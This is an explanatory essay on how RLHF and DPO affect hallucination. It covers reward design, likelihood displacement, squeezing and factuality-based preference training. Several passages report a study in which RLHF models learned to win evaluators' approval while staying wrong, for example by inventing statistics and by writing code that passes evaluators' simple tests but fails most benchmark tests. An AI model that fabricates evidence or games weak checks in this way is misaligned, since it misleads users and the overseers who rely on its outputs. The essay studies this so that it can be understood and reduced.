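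For programming, Wen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on correct programs. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests. A correct program had to pass all of them, about 34 on average. The reward was a realistic substitute for human judgement, since its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

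The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments. They could consult the passage or run the code, but they did not know which model they were judging. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task.

| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
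|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. For the last row, Wen and colleagues used only questions that both versions of the model answered wrongly, so the rise can't come from the RLHF model failing on different questions. In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

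The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs, so they had not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

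Both the SFT model and the RLHF model made up evidence in their arguments. The SFT model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The RLHF model's arguments were more consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of them. Here, RLHF made an existing tendency to fabricate harder to detect.

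Something similar happened with code. The RLHF model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and those tests often passed. For one problem, the RLHF model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The SFT model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but it had an error that evaluators could easily find.

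To check whether PPO had been set up badly or the models were too small to improve, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. Since the algorithm was the same, the difference came from the reward.

The experiment compares RLHF with SFT and defines quality as correctness on tasks that are hard to check in the time allowed. In the reading task, evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, so their approval was already a poor measure of correctness. Approval and correctness should diverge less on the many everyday requests that people can check at a glance. The programming result also depends on a reward that the researchers designed, but the Chatbot Arena run used votes from ordinary users and produced the same effect.

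### Confident wording and length

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to judge whether an answer was correct. In most preference data, people only say which answer they like better, so style can influence them more. It had already influenced the crowd workers who were impressed by imitations of ChatGPT.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied which properties of an answer affect people's overall ratings. The ratings reflected many kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual mistakes. To find out why, they had models write answers of varying assertiveness. Assertiveness changed how many factual errors annotators thought they saw, so asking people to look for errors does not fully correct for the effect of confident wording on ratings.

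They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model more assertive. Their main experiment studied raters, though, who can learn to reward the opposite. InstructGPT's labelers had instructions to favor humility, and the model hedged on simple questions. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying there was no way to predict this accurately. RLHF seems to push a model toward whatever tone its labelers reward, which may be too confident or too cautious for what the model knows.

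RLHF has a more consistent effect on length, which tends to increase. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models trained on three public helpfulness preference datasets. Longer answers tended to score higher, and much of the improvement in reward during PPO came from the model writing more. When they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, training still produced most of the improvement over the SFT model that ordinary RLHF had given.

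This is a serious problem for evaluations that define quality as preference, because a model may achieve a higher win rate over an SFT model without being more accurate. If each statement is as likely to be false as before, and raters reward the model for making more statements, it will produce more hallucinations per answer and win more comparisons. The longer answers weren't necessarily worse, since extra detail can be useful, and InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 included differences in following instructions that length can't explain.

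## How DPO works, and what it can and cannot change

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, models trained with PPO learned to mislead people when the reward tracked approval, and became more accurate when it tracked correctness. DPO replaces PPO but keeps the preference pairs, so how much it can change depends on how much of the problem came from the algorithm rather than the labels.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

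RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward minus β times its drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, which is that the best possible model for this objective has a simple form:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model and r is the reward. Z(x) is the sum of π₀ · exp(r/β) over every possible answer to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model thus multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1, but only 1.1 at β = 1.

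To see why no other model does better, we can rewrite the objective for one prompt as

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model we choose. The second is zero when our model equals π\* and negative otherwise, so the objective is highest at π\*.

Developers can't use this formula directly, because computing Z(x) would mean adding up every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead turn it around and solve for the reward:

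r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Replacing π\* with the model in training, π, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x) ] − β · log[ π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ] )

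This is the reward model's loss from the first section, with β times the log of the probability ratio in place of the score, so the language model acts as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this loses nothing essential, since any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in this form that ranks answers the same way and leads to the same best model.

The quantity inside σ is the margin. Training starts from the reference model, so at first the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a strength of β · σ(−margin). This strength is 0.5β at the start, close to β for a pair the model ranks badly wrong, and about 0.04β once the margin reaches 3.2. The updates therefore concentrate on pairs the model has not yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model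 could degenerate without this weighting.

### What happens when labelers prefer a false answer

Suppose the reference model gives only two answers to the moon prompt from the first section. It gives the accurate one 60% of the time and the one with three astronauts bouncing like kangaroos 40% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of labelers prefer the kangaroo answer.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60:40 preference for the false answer means its reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the reweighting factor is exp(log(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58. Multiplying the false answer's original odds of 40:60 by 58 gives about 38:1, so the ideal model gives the false answer about 97% of the time.

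The table shows how often the ideal model gives the false answer for other preferences and other values of β.

| Labelers who prefer the false answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 23% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 55% | 83% | 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 97% | 60% | 50% |

At β = 0.1, the false answer becomes as likely as the true one if labelers prefer it just 51% of the time. The same amplification helps if labelers lean towards the true answer, as the first row shows. A higher β weakens both effects because it keeps the model closer to what it learned by copying.

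DPO and PPO have the same ideal solution, since DPO's loss is derived from PPO's objective. If labelers reward confident wording, as Hosking and colleagues found, switching from PPO to DPO does not remove that preference from the data. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) therefore change the labels. They swap the two answers in any pair where the chosen one is less factual than the rejected one, then train with a modified form of DPO.

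The calculation assumes many judgments of each pair and a model that fits them perfectly. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, training stops early, and an update on one prompt affects others. The 97% is therefore the optimum under ideal conditions, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

### How DPO differs from PPO in practice

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, while PPO repeatedly generates and scores new ones. If an odd answer that no labeler saw becomes common during PPO, the reward model scores it, and if the score is low, training makes the answer less likely. In DPO, such an answer can become common without affecting the loss.

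The fixed answers also often come from another model. Researchers call answers sampled from the model being trained "on-policy" data and answers from any other source "off-policy" data. Rafailov and colleagues recommended sampling pairs from the reference model, but expected developers to prefer reusing public datasets. For those datasets, they advised first running SFT on the chosen answers so that the reference model resembles the source of the data more closely.

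DPO differs from SFT mainly in using explicit negative examples. But the loss uses the probability of the whole answer. If a rejected biography contains 29 true claims and one invented prize, DPO pushes down the probability of all 30, except where the chosen answer pushes the same words back up.

None of this made DPO worse at winning approval in the original experiments. In a test with models of about 6 billion parameters, people preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to PPO's 58% of the time. When Rafailov and colleagues tested both models on news articles without further training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones in 36% of cases, compared with 26% for PPO's. The judges were choosing the better summary, so these figures don't measure how much each model invented.

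### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. Training can widen this gap by raising the chosen answer's log-probability, or by lowering both but lowering the rejected answer's much more. The table compares two invented outcomes at β = 0.1.

| | Change in log-probability of chosen answer | Change in log-probability of rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
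|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Intended outcome | +8 | −24 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| Both answers fall | −8 | −40 | 3.2 | 0.04 |

In the last row the loss looks excellent, yet the model is about 3,000 times less likely to write the chosen answer than before. How much this matters depends on the answer's length. Over 200 tokens, a fall of 8 in log-probability makes each token only about 4% less likely on average. If the chosen answer were a single word, the same fall would mean the model almost never wrote it.

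Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the name "likelihood displacement" to a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers, compared with the start of training, while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, such as a rewording, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the derivation does not rule this out, even though π\* makes high-reward answers more likely. They proved that the same DPO loss also follows from a defective version of the objective, in which the drift penalty covers only the answers that appear in the dataset. If some unlabelled answer has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones, the best model for that version gives every labelled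 answer at most 37% (1/e) of its original probability. A model with a low loss may therefore have solved either version.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a stronger argument, that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely. The argument holds if the chosen answers follow the reference model's own distribution, as they roughly do after SFT on those answers. Suppose the reference model gives two chosen answers 50% each, so their average log-probability is −0.69. Any change to these probabilities lowers the average, for instance to −0.78 at 70% and 30%. But the argument does not hold for all preference data, because Razin and colleagues found subsets of real data on which DPO made the chosen answers more likely.

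Several groups have since observed falling probabilities in training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a small open model, both answers' log-probabilities can fall even as the gap between them grows. *ACPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The chosen answer's implicit reward (β times the log of its probability ratio) rose at first and later fell to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. *ACPO* calls this displacement, but a positive reward means that the chosen answer was still more likely than under the reference model. It had lost part of an earlier gain, which is not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

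### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities must add up to 1, so if both labelled answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland argue that most of the lost probability goes to answers the model was already most likely to give, and call this the squeezing effect.

It comes from how a model turns scores for possible next words into probabilities. Training against one word lowers its score and raises every other word's score in proportion to that other word's current probability. The most likely of the other words gains the most, and the rest often become less likely. In this invented example, the model chooses among four words and takes one large training step.

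| Next word | Before | After pushing the rejected word down | After also pushing the chosen word up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 70% | 80% | 61% |
| Runner-up | 20% | 14% | 17% |
| Chosen | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Pushing down the rejected word is enough on its own to make the chosen word less likely too, although neither was the model's most likely word. This squeezing effect is worse when the rejected word is already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces squeezing to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model would hardly ever have given but that still produce larger updates than they should.

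An important objection, shown in the last column, is that DPO always pushes the chosen answer up too, and the squeezing cancels out when the upward and downward pushes happen at the same point in the text with equal strength. Ren concedes this and credits Razin and colleagues with pointing out that analyzing one step is not enough, but he replies that the pushes rarely line up. If one answer begins "In 1969" and the other "Three brave astronauts", they share a context only at the first word, and each push acts separately after that.

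To check this, Ren trained a toy model with a 16-word vocabulary on random sequences. Its predictions became flatter when it trained on chosen sequences alone, but more peaked when it trained on equal numbers of chosen and rejected sequences. The effects of chosen and rejected sequences therefore did not cancel over a whole sequence.

He and Sutherland found the same pattern in real language models. After ten passes of SFT, they switched to DPO and tracked many kinds of answer. Even scrambled sentences that appeared nowhere in the data became less likely much faster than they had under SFT. Probability rose instead for a sequence they built by taking the model's top choice for each next word along the chosen answer. This sequence may be ungrammatical, and the model wouldn't necessarily write it, so it shows where the probability went but not how the answers users get changed. In *Sharpness-Aware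 Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) also tracked the most confident responses of GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, and found that a method designed to limit squeezing kept those responses from becoming more likely.

Razin and colleagues give a different account, in which probability can move to an answer with the opposite meaning. They trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Similar training on Gemma-2B also made "yes" more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the gains went to harmless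 variants such as lowercase "yes".

The explanation lies in how models represent words as lists of numbers. Suppose there are just two numbers, the first for negation and the second for emphasis:

- "No" is (2, 0).
- "Never" is (3, 1).
- "Yes" is (−2, 0).

Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the difference, (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1). The change in a word's score is found by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in this direction and adding the results. The score for "Never" falls by 4 and the score for "No" falls by 2, so the gap between them widens as intended. But the score for "Yes" rises by 2, because the two negative words have so much in common that training the model to tell them apart moves it away from negation. In a real model, training also changes the words' own numbers, which favours the chosen word and can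 outweigh this effect.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal representations of the two answers. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores differing between groups. The chosen answers' probability rose in the groups with low scores, while higher scores led to larger drops. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict these changes. They could not say in general which long answers gain the lost probability.

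### Whether displacement causes hallucination

Squeezing strengthens whatever the model already favours, so its effect on truth depends on what that is. It should make a model more reliable on the capital of Tanzania if the model already leans towards Dodoma, the correct answer, and less reliable if it leans towards Dar es Salaam. The harm Ren shows from DPO is that models repeat the same phrases. Ren and Sutherland's hypothesis that models borrow facts from the answer to another question was about SFT.

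The clearest demonstration of harm comes from Razin and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers with refusals marked as better. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so most of the training pushed down one refusal in favour of another. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose. This is good evidence that displacement can reverse the effect a developer intended, though the experiment tested refusals, not factual accuracy.

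Something similar could happen with facts. If a developer builds each pair by correcting one date in a biography, the two answers are nearly identical, and the lost probability could go to a third date that is also wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several findings that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that displacement is especially dangerous when only a few answers are correct. That fits the idea, but a drop in mathematics scores could have other causes.

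Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on false answers in *The Alignment Paradox*, and it points to a different mechanism. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the margin wider. They argue that this pressure turns uncertain guesses into near-certain ones on facts the model doesn't know. They trained Mistral-7B repeatedly on the same pairs and counted how many of 22,267 factual questions it answered wrongly with at least 95% probability. The count rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped the margin, the count after eight passes was 1,559 and accuracy did not fall.

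Since the cap was the only difference, margin growth probably caused the extra errors. But the model already made about 1,600 such errors before this training began, so a single pass of DPO added almost none. The cap works much like stopping early, because a pair that reaches it no longer contributes to training. The practical danger is small for a developer who makes one or two passes. Huang and colleagues did not find the same runaway growth in Qwen3-8B.

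Their experiment also does not test displacement, because a margin can grow whether or not the chosen answer's probability falls. A direct test would train one model on factual pairs with high CHES scores and another on factual pairs with low scores, then count the false statements each makes. Without such a test, it is reasonable to suspect that displacement leads to hallucination, but the link is unconfirmed.

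### Remedies

The most popular remedy is to train on the model's own answers. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for doing this in vision-language models. One is that DPO reweights the reference model, so an answer that model would almost never give stays rare. If its probability is one in a trillion, a reward advantage of 1 at β = 0.1 multiplies it by about 22,000, which still leaves it at about 2 in 100 million. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) makes the same argument about corrections written by people or stronger models, and recommends including them in SFT first.

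Second, pairs written by another model may not contain the mistake that this model makes. Suppose it usually reports three dogs in a picture of two. Training against a rejected answer of "five" does not correct "three", whereas the model's own answers will supply "three" as a negative example. Yu and colleagues support this with a proof that, after an off-policy update, the model's most probable wrong word remains more probable than the correct alternatives. However, the proof excludes the correct word in the training answer, which is the one a developer would most want to become more probable than the error.

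On-policy pairs aren't sufficient. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment used the model's own answers and still caused displacement, while a dataset of more distinct answers from other models did not. If every answer the model samples contains the same false claim, no pair of them can train it to drop the claim. Yu and colleagues therefore discard prompts where all or none of the sampled answers contain a hallucination, and use only hallucination-free answers as the chosen ones.

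Ren suggests an approach that needs less compute: running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model to an ordinary one in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. These figures again measure the judges' approval. Ren warns against using the method when rejected answers contain harmful material. It also seems a poor choice when they contain invented facts, because the model would first learn to state them.

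Another common fix adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. In the earlier example, letting the chosen answer's log-probability fall by 8 cut the DPO loss by 0.65. With an SFT term weighted at 0.1, the same fall would add 0.8, so the total loss would rise. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found that it largely suppressed the decline of chosen answers, but had no comparison run without the term. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the SFT term stopped refusals from falling, but filtering out similar pairs raised them more. The term also brings back SFT's problem of rewarding the model for asserting facts it lacks.

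Other researchers change the DPO loss. Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO increases β for an answer as its probability drops below the starting level, and they report less displacement than with DPO and about equally good results. Huang and colleagues cap the margin at 3.8, or lower where the reference model is uncertain. A cap of 3.8 would still allow the outcome in which both answers' probabilities fall, because the margin there was only 3.2.

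## What DPO has done to hallucination in experiments

The DPO loss doesn't measure truth, so DPO's effect on hallucination depends on which answers the training pairs favour. In most public datasets, people or GPT-4 chose the preferred answer for its overall quality. Several research groups have ranked answers by accuracy instead, with very different results.

### Ordinary preference pairs

Zephyr was one of the first open chat models to use DPO. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) started with Mistral 7B, ran SFT on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO for three passes over UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each from different models. GPT-4 had scored the answers for honesty, helpfulness and similar qualities. For each prompt, the answer with the highest average score became the chosen one, and a random one of the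 other three became the rejected one.

Zephyr scored 61.4% on MMLU's exam questions and 57.4% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Tunstall and colleagues did not report either score for the model as it was before DPO, so these figures can't show whether DPO helped.

Tunstall and colleagues compared chat ratings on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. One pass of DPO raised the SFT model's average from 6.64 to 7.00. An extra pass of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-ranked answers instead lowered the SFT model's average to 6.19, so training on the preferred answers alone worked less well than training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. But GPT-4 had also ranked the training answers, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it favours both models trained on its output and long answers that may be wrong.

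One of their examples does concern truth. When asked how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting, the SFT model replied that nobody could digest an "adult-sized helicopter" and that no specific number was known. After DPO, the model answered "Zero" and explained why. They hand-picked the example, so it doesn't show how often DPO had this effect.

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives scores from before and after DPO for Tülu 2, a family of chat models based on Llama 2. The DPO training followed Zephyr's recipe at three model sizes. The table includes AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

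| Parameters | MMLU accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 50.4% → 50.7% | 73.9% → 85.1% | +15% |
| 13 billion | 55.4% → 55.3% | 78.9% → 89.5% | +37% |
| 70 billion | 67.3% → 67.8% | 86.6% → 95.1% | +40% |

Approval rose a lot, but MMLU scores hardly changed. MMLU is multiple choice, so it can't show whether a model has started to write more false sentences. The answers also became longer, which gave the model more opportunities to write them.

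The 70B model's score fell sharply on one test, TydiQA, from 53.6 to 35.8. In TydiQA, the model answers questions in various languages from a supplied passage. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the mostly English training data caused the drop. Answers are scored by word overlap with a reference answer, so longer answers could also have lost points even if they contained nothing false.

They left TruthfulQA out of the comparison because they had discovered that UltraFeedback contains its questions. The overlap is nearly complete, since UltraFeedback has 811 pairs with prompts from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. This also casts doubt on Zephyr's TruthfulQA score.

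### The same pairs for DPO and PPO

A year later, much of the same team removed the overlapping prompts and ran DPO on the 13B Tülu 2 model with 14 preference datasets, one at a time (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*). MMLU accuracy stayed between 54.7% and 55.7%, compared with 55.4% before DPO. For TruthfulQA, they had the model write its own answers and counted those that automatic judges rated both truthful and informative. The score was 56.6% before DPO, rose with 12 of the 14 datasets, and reached 69.3% with UltraFeedback.

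Training on preference pairs can make a model better at avoiding popular misconceptions, even when nobody chose the pairs for that purpose. Some of the gain may come from truthful answers becoming more informative, since the score requires both. Leaked TruthfulQA questions probably contributed little to Zephyr's score. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on only the 811 pairs with TruthfulQA prompts, it scored 55.7%, slightly below its score before that training.

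They then used PPO and DPO to train the same starting model on the same preference pairs, so better labels can't explain any difference between the results. The table gives the TruthfulQA scores.

| Preference data | Who ranked the answers | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Website users | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Website users | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 60.0% | 58.0% |
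| Nectar | A model | 68.1% | 60.1% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 69.3% | 71.5% |

DPO scored higher than PPO on TruthfulQA with four of the five training datasets, and by 2.5 points on average over all five. On MMLU the two algorithms differed by 0.1 points. PPO had the higher average across all the tests, mainly because of coding, safety and reasoning. Changing the dataset moved DPO's TruthfulQA score by 13 points and PPO's by 17. The choice of algorithm therefore usually mattered much less than the choice of pairs, as one would expect from two methods with the same ideal solution.

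TruthfulQA covers only misconceptions, however. A model can learn to reject the myth that the color red angers bulls and still invent details about a little-known actor.

### When the chosen answer is the false one

Chaduvula and colleagues looked for false statements in a wider range of answers. They started from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as factual or hallucinated. They also had a model rewrite some correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. They then balanced the mix and trained seven chat models on the resulting 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to new prompts from 0 to 10 for accuracy, and they counted any answer below 5 as a hallucination. The last column shows F-DPO, their modified version of DPO.

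| Model | Before DPO | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. Some of the increases are small enough to be chance. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 test prompts, so the rise for Qwen2.5-14B would be four answers. But standard DPO also raised the rate in six of the seven models on a second test set, 805 prompts from AlpacaEval.

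The two models that improved had started with hallucination rates above 40%. In a separate helpfulness test, GPT-4o-mini had also rated nearly half of their original answers as inadequate, so DPO may have helped them mainly by teaching them to answer these prompts properly. On AlpacaEval, standard DPO raised Llama-3.2-1B's hallucination rate from 11% to 15%.

The first of F-DPO's two changes is to the labels. Chaduvula and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers wherever the chosen one was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual. The swap alone lowered the hallucination rate in all five models they tested. Qwen2-7B's rate fell from 23.8% to 17.6%, just below its 18.2% before DPO. Llama-3-8B returned to within 0.2 points of its rate before DPO, and the other three models fell below theirs.

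This is good evidence that the labels caused the harm, because the loss stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about how much harm ordinary datasets do, because Chaduvula and colleagues had rebalanced the data to cover every combination of labels, so it may have contained more pairs than usual in which the preferred answer was false.

The second change affects pairs with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one. For these, the loss becomes

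loss = −log σ( margin − βλ )

The margin is the same quantity as in ordinary DPO. Developers choose λ, and Chaduvula and colleagues recommend 100. At β = 0.1, the value Tunstall and colleagues used for Zephyr, a λ of 100 subtracts 10 from the margin. An ordinary pair has almost no effect on the model once its margin reaches 3.2, but a pair with the subtraction still has half its full effect at a margin of 10. The model therefore keeps learning from the difference between true and false answers long after it would have stopped learning from a difference in style.

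Huang and colleagues found that stopping the margin at 3.8 prevented confident errors, so it is surprising that a much larger margin would help. Their preference pairs were not about truth, which may be why a growing margin did harm in their experiment. The two results don't directly conflict, because Chaduvula and colleagues graded written answers and did not count errors made with high confidence.

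With both changes, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. The method doesn't always work, though, since Gemma-2-2B's rate ended higher than it started. The separate effect of the second change is a little uncertain because its published scores are identical for Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B on all three measures, which looks like a copying error.

A more serious weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results. The models could have learned to write what GPT-4o-mini accepts, including any errors it fails to notice. Its scores agreed well with human ones on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they didn't measure only accuracy. In one published example, a model complied with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, and gave F-DPO's refusal a 9. Some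 of the fall in "hallucination" may therefore come from more refusals.

### Ranking answers only by accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, dropped general quality from the ranking altogether. Their method, FactTune, builds preference pairs without human labels:

1. A model writes several answers to each prompt, for example ten short biographies of one person.
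2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into separate claims.
3. An automatic scorer estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the chosen answer.

Ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so there were almost 13,000 pairs for the 288 people in the training set. A second dataset had questions about medical conditions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are.

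The researchers tried two ways of scoring claims for truth. One was the automatic version of FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The other uses a base model's confidence and needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns a claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and the base model answers it 20 times. Suppose 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953. If the model is well calibrated, those percentages are also the chances that each year is right. The claim's score is the chance that a randomly sampled answer is right, which is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

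The wording of the question affects the score. If GPT-3.5 had written the question as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the base model might have split its answers between the cello and basketball, which would have given a low score to a claim the model had learned well.

Although the confidence score can discourage guessing, this method also can't detect or correct an error that the model makes consistently. A model that always gives Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania would earn a perfect score of 1 for that answer.

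The table shows the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's general chat model, trained with RLHF. Tian and colleagues trained the other three for these tasks.

| Model | Biographies: true / false facts | Share true | Medical answers: true / false facts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| SFT only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
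| FactTune, Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| FactTune, confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 / 5.2 | 71.0% |

When the preference pairs were chosen by checking answers against Wikipedia, FactTune's share of false facts was about half that of Llama-2-Chat on both tasks. This doesn't show that DPO is better than RLHF, because Meta trained Llama-2-Chat to handle almost any request, while FactTune's pairs rewarded accuracy on the tasks in the test. The SFT model is a fairer baseline, and DPO improved on it by 19 points for biographies and 18 for medical answers.

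Tian and colleagues also applied the Wikipedia version to Llama-2-Chat. False facts per biography fell from 6.3 to 4.4, and the share of true facts rose from 77.4% to 82.1%. So preference pairs based on factual accuracy could still improve a model that had been through RLHF, although by much less. The same automatic fact-checker helped create the training pairs and graded the answers, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

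### Why more accurate examples made a model worse

In *Flame*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study with Llama 2 7B to test whether taking the chosen answers from a more accurate source makes a model more accurate. (This is Sheng-Chieh Lin, not the Stephanie Lin of TruthfulQA.) They gave the base model a tool that looked up relevant text, which made its biographies much more accurate. They then used those biographies to train the model to write without the tool.

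| Training | FActScore | True / false facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| None, but with the search tool | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on search-aided biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO with search-aided biographies chosen over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

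In the last row, the chosen answers were more accurate than anything the model could write on its own, yet training on them produced by far the worst model. That model stated about 11 more false facts per biography than the SFT model it started from, and slightly fewer true ones.

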